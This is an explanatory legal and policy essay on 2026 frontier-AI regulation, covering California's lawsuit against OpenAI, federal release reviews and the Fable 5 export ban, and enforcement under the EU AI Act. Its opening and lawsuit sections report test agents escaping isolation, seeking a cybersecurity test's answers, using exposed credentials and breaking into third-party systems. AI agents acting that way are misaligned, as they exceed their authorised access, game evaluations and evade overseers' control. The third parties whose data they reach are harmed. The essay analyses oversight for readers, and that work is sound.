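In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a supposedly isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) gives the state's figures of about 700 agents and an intrusion lasting roughly two and a half days. According to Hugging Face, the agents were apparently looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test and gained access to five customer datasets. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later.

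On 16 November Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The first page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's section on abating a public nuisance, but not SB 53.

The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict controls and constant oversight of its experiments while ignoring or missing signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's computers. He also alleges that OpenAI let agents into third-party systems without authorisation. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the complaint covers access to software repositories,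 websites and government databases, including access to non-public data on Australian government sites in June.

A public nuisance interferes with rights shared by a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the testing's social value. Nuisance law began with problems such as blocked roads and foul air, but California's courts have since applied it more broadly. In People v. ConAgra (2017), an appeal court held companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous, and required them to help pay for its removal. The companies' knowledge mattered a great deal in that case, which may be why Bonta stresses that OpenAI "knowingly" developed dangerous models without safeguards. The comparison is imperfect because the lead paint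 was already on the walls of identifiable houses, whereas much of the danger Bonta describes lies in attacks that have not happened.

### Why not SB 53?

Bonta's office has not explained its choice of laws, but SB 53's text suggests some reasons. The duty to publish a transparency report starts when a developer deploys a model, but the July attack came from models under test. OpenAI had not released one of the two, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

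The duty to report incidents is also a poor fit. The Hugging Face attack killed and injured nobody, and it did far less than $1 billion in damage. The category that might still apply covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. But it excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, and the two sides could argue at length over what OpenAI had designed its cybersecurity test to elicit.

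SB 53 would apply most strongly to these events through OpenAI's framework, which has to address risks from internal use, and through the ban on misleading statements. But the difference in remedies probably mattered more here. The attorney general can win a fine under SB 53, while the older laws let the state ask a judge to change how the company works. Bonta wants orders to stop the alleged practices and abate the nuisance, restitution, the surrender of profits derived from the violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation. *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the orders would require monitoring systems and secure testing environments. At $2,500 each, the state would have to prove 400 violations by one defendant to match a single maximum penalty under SB 53, but courts can count unfair competition violations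 generously, for instance by the number of misleading communications.

If the state sues under the older laws, it could still use a breach of SB 53 as evidence of unfair competition without seeking SB 53's own penalty. A business practice is "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law if it breaks almost any other statute, and the California Legislature made SB 53's duties cumulative with other obligations.

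Unlike the Midas Project's complaints, Bonta's lawsuit challenges how OpenAI tests models and what it tells the public about that testing. The orders he seeks would apply mostly before any release decision, and GPT-6 Astra can stay on sale throughout. But inadequate isolation during testing is the sort of risk that an outsider could never have found in a system card, and neither SB 53 nor any letter to a company would have stopped it.

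### What OpenAI says

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and described an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with misaligned model activity, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A fuller version of his statement, in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, lists a detailed technical report, an independent report that OpenAI commissioned and published, notices to the affected organisations, and stronger safeguards across its research systems.

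The steps since July are to OpenAI's credit and could persuade a judge that some of the orders are no longer necessary, but they do little to show whether its earlier assurances were true. OpenAI's claim that other companies share the problem has some support. METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on instructions to the models to behave (Johnson 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). However, other companies' conduct is not usually a defence to a charge of misleading the public, and if the whole industry knew of the danger, Bonta could more easily argue that the attack was foreseeable.

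No court has ruled on any of this. The state's figures on the attack are allegations, though several come from OpenAI's own reports.

### Subpoenas as a route to documents

A subpoena is a legal order to produce documents or give evidence. California's attorney general can issue one during an investigation, before filing any lawsuit, and can ask a court to enforce it. The recipient also has to say whether a document exists. The journalists and parliamentarians who questioned Google had no such power.

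Several states used this route or a similar one after July. On 4 August a group of attorneys general sent OpenAI a joint letter. The *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) demands all materials about how OpenAI discovered the intrusion, the unreleased model involved, internal reviews, and cases in which models had found and used exposed login details on other services. The group also demanded that OpenAI stop the tests that had led to the hacking until it could show it could run them responsibly.

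Alabama followed with a subpoena. *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026) says the investigation aims to find out whether the company broke the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer protection laws. The published subpoena (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026) also covers OpenAI's parent companies, subsidiaries, employees and board members, which makes it harder to keep a document out of reach by storing it in another part of the group. Consumer protection statutes are a broad tool for this purpose because every state has one and they require no special law on AI.

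California served its own subpoena on 30 September. According to the complaint, which Johnson quotes, OpenAI handed over only a "smattering" of material that was already public, some of its blog posts, and a few dozen partly redacted messages to outsiders that described selected incidents in general terms. Bonta says that OpenAI withheld the full extent of the incidents it knew about. Pusateri says that the company has engaged constructively with the office and will continue to. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can reply politely and often without handing over what investigators want.

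OpenAI's answers to the investigators were thin, but in them it acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, Xinhua reports. It had publicly disclosed only 27. The public learned of the other 50 or more because the state put the number in its complaint. IBTimes UK cautions that these are cases the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Readers of OpenAI's published reports could not have known that the public list covered only about a third of the total.

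The attorney general decides what to ask for and what to reveal. An outsider has no right to see what comes back and cannot require the office to ask about, for example, the missing loss-of-control tiers. The lawsuit may make more information public, because once a civil case is under way the state can demand documents and question witnesses under the court's supervision. OpenAI will probably ask for a protective order over the sensitive material, but California's courts presume that their records are open unless a judge seals them. Bonta's office has also asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, so researchers and former employees can contribute.

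### When a private person may sue

Four days before Bonta sued, four advocacy groups (the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) filed their own suit in the same court. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as defendants. The groups cite the Hugging Face attack and later incidents, including an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. They want far more than Bonta has asked for. They seek a halt to further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

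Before a judge considers that request, the groups have to show that they have the right to sue. The Unfair Competition Law once let almost anyone bring a case on behalf of the public. Some lawyers abused it by threatening small businesses over trivial breaches, and in November 2004 California's voters approved Proposition 64 to stop them. Since then, private plaintiffs can sue only if they were injured and lost money or property because of the unfair practice. The attorney general and certain local prosecutors do not have to show any loss.

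Federal courts sometimes treat the denial of information that a law entitles people to as an injury in itself. Proposition 64 also requires a loss of money or property, so a researcher who wanted to read a withheld system card has no claim on that ground alone. A paying customer might. In Kwikset v. Superior Court (2011), the California Supreme Court allowed a claim by people who had bought locks wrongly labelled "Made in U.S.A." because they would not otherwise have bought them. By the same reasoning, someone who paid for ChatGPT because of a false assurance about safety has lost the price of a subscription. But the customer must have relied on that assurance, which is hard to show when the complaint is that the company published nothing. Users of the free version have an even weaker case because they paid nothing.

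Campaign groups can instead argue that they lost staff time. In California Medical Association v. Aetna (2023), an association of doctors had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy that it considered unlawful. The court held that this could count as lost money or property, provided that the group was responding to a threat to its mission and had not spent the time preparing to sue. An AI safety group that diverted staff to warn its members about escaped agents might qualify on the same basis, and time sheets would help it prove the diversion. The five companies will presumably answer that the groups would have been campaigning about AI anyway, and that no group can trace its costs to each company separately.

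It is unclear whether a private plaintiff could use the unfair competition law to enforce SB 53. The question matters to anyone who has complained to the attorney general and heard nothing. The California Supreme Court has allowed unfair competition claims based on statutes that give private people no right to sue, unless the legislature has clearly barred them. Only the attorney general can sue for SB 53's civil penalty, but the statute does not expressly reserve every kind of action to that office, and its closing provisions preserve rights and remedies under existing law. A customer who lost money could argue that a missing transparency report is an unlawful business practice and ask a court to order the developer to publish it.

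The companies would reply that the legislature meant to have a single enforcer, and that the argument would allow private suits that lawmakers left out. Courts have rejected some attempts to bring private suits this way, notably in insurance. I think the wording of SB 53 favours the customer, but no court appears to have decided the point. A private plaintiff who won could obtain an injunction and the return of money, but not damages or penalties. The time limit is a generous four years from when the claim arises.

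Private plaintiffs can also sue for public nuisance, but only if they have suffered a special injury beyond that of the general public. Hugging Face, which had to investigate and repair the intrusion, would have a much better case than any campaign group.

### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have followed California with their own frontier AI laws, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. The act takes effect at the start of 2027.

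California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, while New York gives 72 hours. With a short deadline, officials hear of an incident while the company is still investigating it, so the first report may be wrong.

The version that New York's legislature first passed, in June 2025, was stricter on redaction than SB 53. A developer would have had to keep the full text of its safety protocol while the model was in use and for five years afterward, and to show it to the attorney general on request with only the redactions that federal law requires. SB 53 sets a flat five-year period and itself gives no such right of access to California's attorney general, who must rely on general investigative powers. Bonta's experience with OpenAI's redacted answers suggests that an express right would have been useful.

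Neither California nor New York requires a developer to hire an independent auditor to check its compliance. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its approach to using third parties and to report how much they were involved, but a company that used none could report that. An audit requirement would have helped in both of the Midas Project's cases, because an auditor with access could have found out whether OpenAI had assigned the missing tiers.

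New York also leaves enforcement to its attorney general, and private people can't sue under the act. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, so complainants will be able to write to a specialist body as well as the attorney general. Congress could override state laws of this kind, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

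## The US government's release reviews of 2026

California can penalise a developer for missing or misleading safety documents, but the company still decides whether to release a model. In 2026 the federal government began to influence that decision, although Congress had given no agency the power to license AI models. Officials used private requests, a voluntary review scheme and an export control letter, and published very little about any of them.

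### From a request to an executive order

In the spring the White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had limited to a few partners because of the model's hacking ability. The Wall Street Journal first reported the request. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, officials seemed to fear that the model's abilities would reach the wrong hands, and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more customers as well as the government. The White House had no specific authority to block a model and no stated threshold for doing so. Anthropic could in theory have refused, but that would have worsened an already poor relationship. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the arrangement "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". Organisations that had hoped for access and wanted to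 object had only a news report to respond to.

President Trump planned to sign an order setting out a review process on 21 May, but he pulled back because he worried it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model. Some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and the order Trump signed on 2 June allows 30.

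The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, gave officials 60 days to design the review scheme. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. A developer may ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who receive it early. The 30 days of government access come before the release to those partners, so a general release may come some time later. Because the test covers only hacking, the order offers little to someone who fears that a model could help make a biological weapon.

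Nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing or clearance, and the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. If officials made the voluntary scheme compulsory, critics could accuse them of ignoring the first of these clauses but could not sue on the order itself. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) pointed out that the first clause also "does not speak to export controls".

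### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, forbidding it to give foreign nationals access to either model without a licence from his department. The ban applied in the United States and abroad, including to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

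Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which export control officials send privately to tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on goods that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The second is an odd basis for the licence requirement, because the requirement also covered Canadians.

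Using a model over the internet probably does not count as an export. The Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software generally did not. A pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators think it has none now. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Fable's users send questions and get answers but never see the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Commerce's best reply is probably that remote access allows distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But under the department's own rules, potential access to a technology is not a release of it, so its legal position looks weak.

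In the letter, Lutnick gave no reason for the restrictions, according to a Bloomberg story carried by News Times (2026). The public could read the letter only because Bloomberg obtained a copy and published it four days later. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a possible way to bypass Fable's safeguards.

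The evidence turned out to be a report by researchers at Amazon, which sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service. They had got Fable to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result of its own tests, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

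On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick 12 questions. Their letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) asked what evidence the department had, whether unrestricted models had the same ability, and who would decide when to restore access. A judge reviewing the ban would have asked similar questions. The members also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Act sets out for emerging technologies. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, answered some of the questions at a hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). He said that there had been no interagency review because this kind of Commerce letter did not require one, and that the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was responsible for assessing the models.

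On 26 June Lutnick partly lifted the ban by allowing Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex to a second letter. He did so because he had decided that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless coding requests. It had also promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back "should circumstances change". Spencer Fane notes that he set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal.

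Amazon's report affected a release far more than the open letter and street protest over Gemini 2.5 Pro did. It is unclear whether Amazon wanted the models taken down. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny this, and said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". Researchers without such contacts can now report ways to bypass Fable's safeguards through a programme Anthropic opened after the ban, but Anthropic decides what to do about them.

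### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June as a preview for about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the participants. OpenAI put it more mildly, saying that it had limited the preview at the government's request and had "shared" the participants with officials. The difference matters in law because, of the two, only approval is a decision by an official. OpenAI cited no legal duty to restrict the release, and said that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

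CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 8 July Axios reported that the company had clearance to release the model, and OpenAI opened it to everyone the next day. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to everyone after the US government signed off* (2026) called it the first American frontier model cleared for release through a federal review. The public learned of the clearance from the press and the company, neither of which gave the reasoning an official would have to defend in court.

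The administration finished its voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline and presented it three days later at the White House to companies that had already sent back edits to a draft. The companies could read the final text at the meeting but not scan or photograph it, so they now rely largely on memory, Axios reported in September. Sources told Axios that the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, which anyone can download (Axios, *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). The executive order classifies the hacking test and the threshold, but not the framework. An official said that the White House would not "broadcast" material to everyone merely because it was unclassified (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

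Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released stronger models since August. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, is an obvious candidate for review. Anthropic promised in June to give officials early access to any model that materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so its autumn models may well have been reviewed too. But because the framework and the list of trusted partners are both secret, outsiders have no official record of whether these models or Gemini 4 were reviewed, when the 30 days began, or what changes officials requested. The accord that AI companies signed with Trump in September, which adds outside auditors, is also voluntary.

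Companies still have good reason to take part. Kessler told the House committee that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's distribution, and that developers tempted to bypass the executive order's process now know this.

### What a court could review

Most challenges to federal agencies rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which generally lets courts review only "final agency action". Under the Supreme Court's test in Bennett v. Spear (1997), the agency must have finished deciding, and its decision must settle someone's rights or duties or have other legal consequences. The spring request probably fails the second part because Anthropic was free to refuse. OpenAI's limited preview and a framework that companies may ignore have the same problem. Requests from the White House are even harder to challenge because the Act does not treat the president as an agency.

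A challenger could quote Kessler and argue that these requests were in effect orders. Courts sometimes allow such claims. In National Rifle Association v. Vullo (2024), the Supreme Court let the NRA pursue a claim that a New York official had coerced insurers into dropping it. But a customer shut out of the GPT-5.6 preview would also have to show that the government caused the exclusion. In Murthy v. Missouri (2024), the Court held that social media users who blamed official pressure for the removal of posts lacked standing, because they could not tie particular removals to particular pressure. OpenAI's customers would have had better evidence, since the company said publicly that it was acting at the government's request, but they would also have needed a ruling within 13 days.

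The 12 June letter, by contrast, bound Anthropic under threat of criminal penalties, so it easily counts as final. But section 4821 of title 50 of the US Code exempts decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the chapter on judicial review, so the restriction that most clearly had legal force was the hardest to challenge in court in the ordinary way. Congress exempted export controls partly because they involve foreign policy and intelligence, which judges are reluctant to second-guess.

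A challenger can still argue that the Commerce Department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. The first argument rarely succeeds. In Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo (2022), a Chinese clothing manufacturer argued that the department had no power to put it on an export blacklist over alleged forced labour. The federal appeals court in Washington heard the claim, but required the company to show that the department had violated a clear and mandatory limit in the statute, and denied it an injunction. Under that standard, Commerce could win even if it is wrong about whether remote access is an export, unless the Act clearly rules out its reading.

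The constitutional argument is stronger, but it mainly helps the developer. In Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment (2014), the same court held that a company ordered to sell its wind farms on security grounds should have received notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to reply. Anthropic got a letter without specifics and a verbal account of the evidence. It chose to comply and negotiate, which got its models back in 18 days.

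One customer, Legion LegalTech, did sue. The company, whose software drafts and manages legal cases, had a contract for Fable 5 and employed developers in Canada. On 23 June it asked the federal court in Washington to vacate the directive, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It also argued that no export classification covered cloud-hosted models. Legion had clearly suffered an injury, and it blamed the government because Anthropic had merely obeyed the directive, as TechRadar's *'Way out of line': The US government is being sued* recounts. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, and by 7 July Legion had dropped its claims, Sawicki (2026) reported in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*.

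So no judge decided whether the ban was lawful. Courts can still hear a case about a restriction that has ended if it was too short to litigate and could well be imposed on the same plaintiff again. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls, which would have helped Legion make that argument, but a small company that has its software back has little reason to pay to litigate.

People who wanted more caution were in a worse position than Legion. There was no licence to challenge, and OpenAI's green light had no obvious legal status, so they could complain only that the government had failed to stop a release. In Heckler v. Chaney (1985), death row prisoners sued after the Food and Drug Administration refused to act against the unapproved use of lethal injection drugs. The Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce. A statute can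 overcome that presumption by setting out when the agency must act. No federal statute yet does that for frontier models, though bills in Congress would make approval compulsory.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how much a formal decision helps a challenger. In February the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models. Anthropic sued in March, and in August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had acted illegally by punishing the company for its views (Huamani 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). The government is expected to contest the ruling. Still, Anthropic had a specific decision to challenge, which the judge could compare with the statute and the officials' public statements, and it had the money to litigate for five months.

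### Secrecy and the records lawsuit

The administration has reasonable arguments for moving fast and keeping its test classified. If a bypass did unlock a model's full hacking ability, attackers could use it within hours, while a hearing would take weeks and might publicize the method. Publishing the test would reveal to foreign intelligence services what the United States worries about, and would let developers train models to score just below the threshold. Kessler also told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

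These arguments support keeping the test and the details of a bypass secret. They are much less persuasive as reasons for hiding who decides, how long a review takes, how officials choose trusted partners, and how a company can contest the result. A Semafor columnist noted that nobody approves medicines by secret methods, but suspected that the White House was keeping quiet because it did not yet have much of a system to reveal. That explanation would be less sinister, but it would not reassure people who rely on the reviews. Anthropic, which has the most experience of the process, said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set by statute.

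Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, suspects favouritism in the reviews. It argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) that the administration set them up without any legal authority and has a record of using regulatory power to reward or punish companies. On 7 August the group requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records without showing they have been harmed. On 1 September it sued the Commerce and Treasury departments and two White House offices, and asked for a preliminary injunction. It later narrowed its request to the framework, the documents identifying the trusted partners, the terms on which companies join a related cybersecurity clearinghouse, and the legal authority for both schemes.

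On 30 October the government told Protect Democracy that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). It did have to provide an index of the records and their lengths, which lists a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated 31 July and a draft executive order that discusses legal authority.

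The government withheld the framework under exemptions for classified information, for material that other statutes protect, and for internal deliberations. The exemption for deliberations is hard to justify for a finished document that officials had shown to the companies it affects. The claim that the framework is classified also seems inconsistent with the official's remark in August, although parts of the framework may quote the classified threshold. Judges usually defer to the government on classification, so Protect Democracy probably has the best chance of obtaining the passages on procedure. Even if it won completely, outsiders would learn only how the reviews are meant to work, because the narrowed request does not cover the test results for any model.

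## The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has by law many of the powers that American officials improvised in 2026. It can demand a developer's safety documents, test a model itself and take the model off the European market. Its AI Office does most of this work. But the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not require a licence to release a model, so the developer still decides when to release it and outsiders have no approval to contest. Developers send their fullest safety report to the AI Office, and the public may get only a summary.

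### What the developer writes, and who reads it

The Act's strictest duties for models apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". It presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 55 requires the developer, whom the Act calls the provider, to test such a model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce its risks to the EU as a whole, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Article 53 requires technical documentation and a few other documents for general-purpose models of all sizes, with some exemptions for open-source models.

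Neither article requires a public safety report or sets a date for one. The detail comes from a voluntary code of practice. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, translated the duties on systemic risk into commitments with deadlines. Together the Act and the Code produce these documents:

| Document | Required by | Reader | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
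| Notice that a model has passed the threshold | Act | Commission | Two weeks |
| Technical documentation | Act | AI Office | On request |
| Summary of training data | Act | Public | Release in the EU |
| Safety framework | Code | AI Office | Five business days after the company confirms it |
| Model report | Code | AI Office | Release in the EU, or up to 15 business days later |
| Summaries of the framework and model report | Code | Public, where needed to assess or reduce risk | None |

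The model report resembles Anthropic's Risk Report more than a system card. In the report, the developer explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold, and whether outsiders influenced the decision. The developer also attaches any reports by independent evaluators, or justifies having none. The AI Office receives the report with no redactions except those that national security law requires.

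A developer can take the extra 15 business days only if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and the developer sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must give the reasons for going ahead and any significant changes in the risks. This is a sensible compromise, because officials get the central argument at once and the supporting evidence within three weeks. Google published its first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro 16 business days after the release. If the Code had applied and Google had sent officials a full report that day, it would have missed the extended deadline by one day.

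The deadline runs from the date a model is first supplied in the EU. xAI brought Grok 4.5 to Europe five days after its launch, so Americans had the model before a European deadline could start.

The public is in a weaker position because developers that sign the Code promise to publish summaries only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may leave out commercially sensitive material. They need not publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one they have already assessed. A European who wants a timely public document is better off relying on the transparency report that California's SB 53 requires.

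### How far the Code binds

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Meta still has to comply with Article 55, but it may show compliance in another way and has not promised when a report will arrive.

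Signing the Code has a modest legal effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, says that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. So a developer cannot prove that it obeyed the Act merely by following the Code, and missing one of the Code's deadlines does not in itself prove a breach.

A report that is a week late would therefore make a weak case on its own. The developer could answer that it had assessed the risks on time, as Article 55 requires, and was only slow to write up the assessment. A thin report gives the Commission a stronger case, because missing tests or poor reasoning suggest that the assessment itself was inadequate. But only the AI Office can read the full report, so an outsider would have to make that argument from the published summary. The Commission can also take commitments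 under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

The AI Act cannot yet be enforced against some of the models that started the argument about late model cards, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025. Enforcement begins in August 2027 for models already on the market before August 2025, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

### Who can complain

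Article 89 gives "downstream providers", companies that build AI systems on a general-purpose model, the right to complain. Legion LegalTech, the American company that sued over the Fable ban, is a typical example. Under the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), they can complain about any breach of Articles 53 to 55. The company must explain why it qualifies and give the Commission enough information to assess the allegation, but it does not have to prove a loss. There is no filing deadline, but the Commission can fine a developer only within five years of the conduct, a period that restarts whenever the Commission takes a step in its investigation.

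Complaining is commercially risky because the company must give its name and the developer can read the file when defending itself. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that the Commission keeps the personal data for ten years after closing the file. A small firm would hesitate to accuse a supplier its product depends on. It also has no right to read the model report it is complaining about.

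A campaign group might qualify as a downstream provider by building a simple chatbot on top of a commercial model and offering it under its own name. The Act treats anyone who offers an AI system this way as a provider, even if the system is free. The AI Office might dismiss the chatbot as a contrivance, but the definition does not depend on the provider's motive or size.

Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The panel has 60 members, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A late document doesn't meet either condition for an alert. But the panel can ask the Commission to demand information the panel needs for its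 work, so it is the only outside body with a realistic chance of getting a missing report to someone independent. Researchers can send evidence to the panel's members, but the members don't have to act on it, and the Commission doesn't have to act on an alert.

Everyone else can use a complaints tool, but it does not cover the model's safety documents. Under Article 85, any person or organisation may complain about a breach of the Act to a market surveillance authority, the kind of body that polices product safety. These authorities supervise AI systems such as chatbots, while only the Commission supervises the underlying models. The AI Office acts as the authority for systems such as ChatGPT, whose developer also built the model. But the instructions for the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* exclude breaches of Articles 53 to 55. A user can therefore use the tool to complain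 to the AI Office that ChatGPT manipulates people, but not that OpenAI filed no report on the model.

Campaigners have only informal routes. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office monitors concerns raised by citizens, so a letter may have some influence. National authorities can ask the Commission to use its powers over a model, and a group could try to persuade one to do so. The AI Office also runs an anonymous reporting tool for people who work with developers. As in California, an employee may be the best source on a document that nobody outside the company has seen.

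Consumer organisations may have a stronger route than any the Act's chapter on enforcement against model developers offers outsiders. Article 110, which the amending law brought into effect on 27 July 2026, adds the AI Act to the laws that approved consumer bodies can enforce through representative actions, lawsuits on behalf of consumers as a group. An approved body can seek an injunction in a national court without proving that any consumer lost money, and can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose evidence. It would have to show that the breach harms or may harm consumers collectively. A developer would object that only the Commission may enforce the rules on models, and the courts have not settled the point.

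### Confidentiality and the developer's rights

Article 78 requires everyone who applies the Act to protect the trade secrets and other confidential information they obtain, including technical documentation and model reports. It binds the experts the Commission hires as well as its staff. The rule has a good justification, since developers would send much less candid reports if competitors could read them. But it means that an official who finds a report inadequate cannot simply publish it to prove the point. Requests under the EU's general rules on access to documents are subject to similar exceptions for commercial interests.

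The developer has much better access to the case against it than outside challengers do. Article 94 gives it the procedural rights that EU law gives to sellers of ordinary products, including reasons for a decision and normally at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds detailed rules for cases that may end in a fine. The developer has at least 21 days to reply to the Commission's preliminary findings, in up to 50 pages plus annexes. It can see the documents the findings mention, with secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can read nearly the whole file unredacted, under disclosure terms similar to a protective order.

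A complainant has no comparable access to the file. If the Commission opened a case because of a downstream provider's complaint, it must let that company give its views before deciding to close the case, so the company can at least object. A campaign group that supplied the same evidence in a letter gets no such chance.

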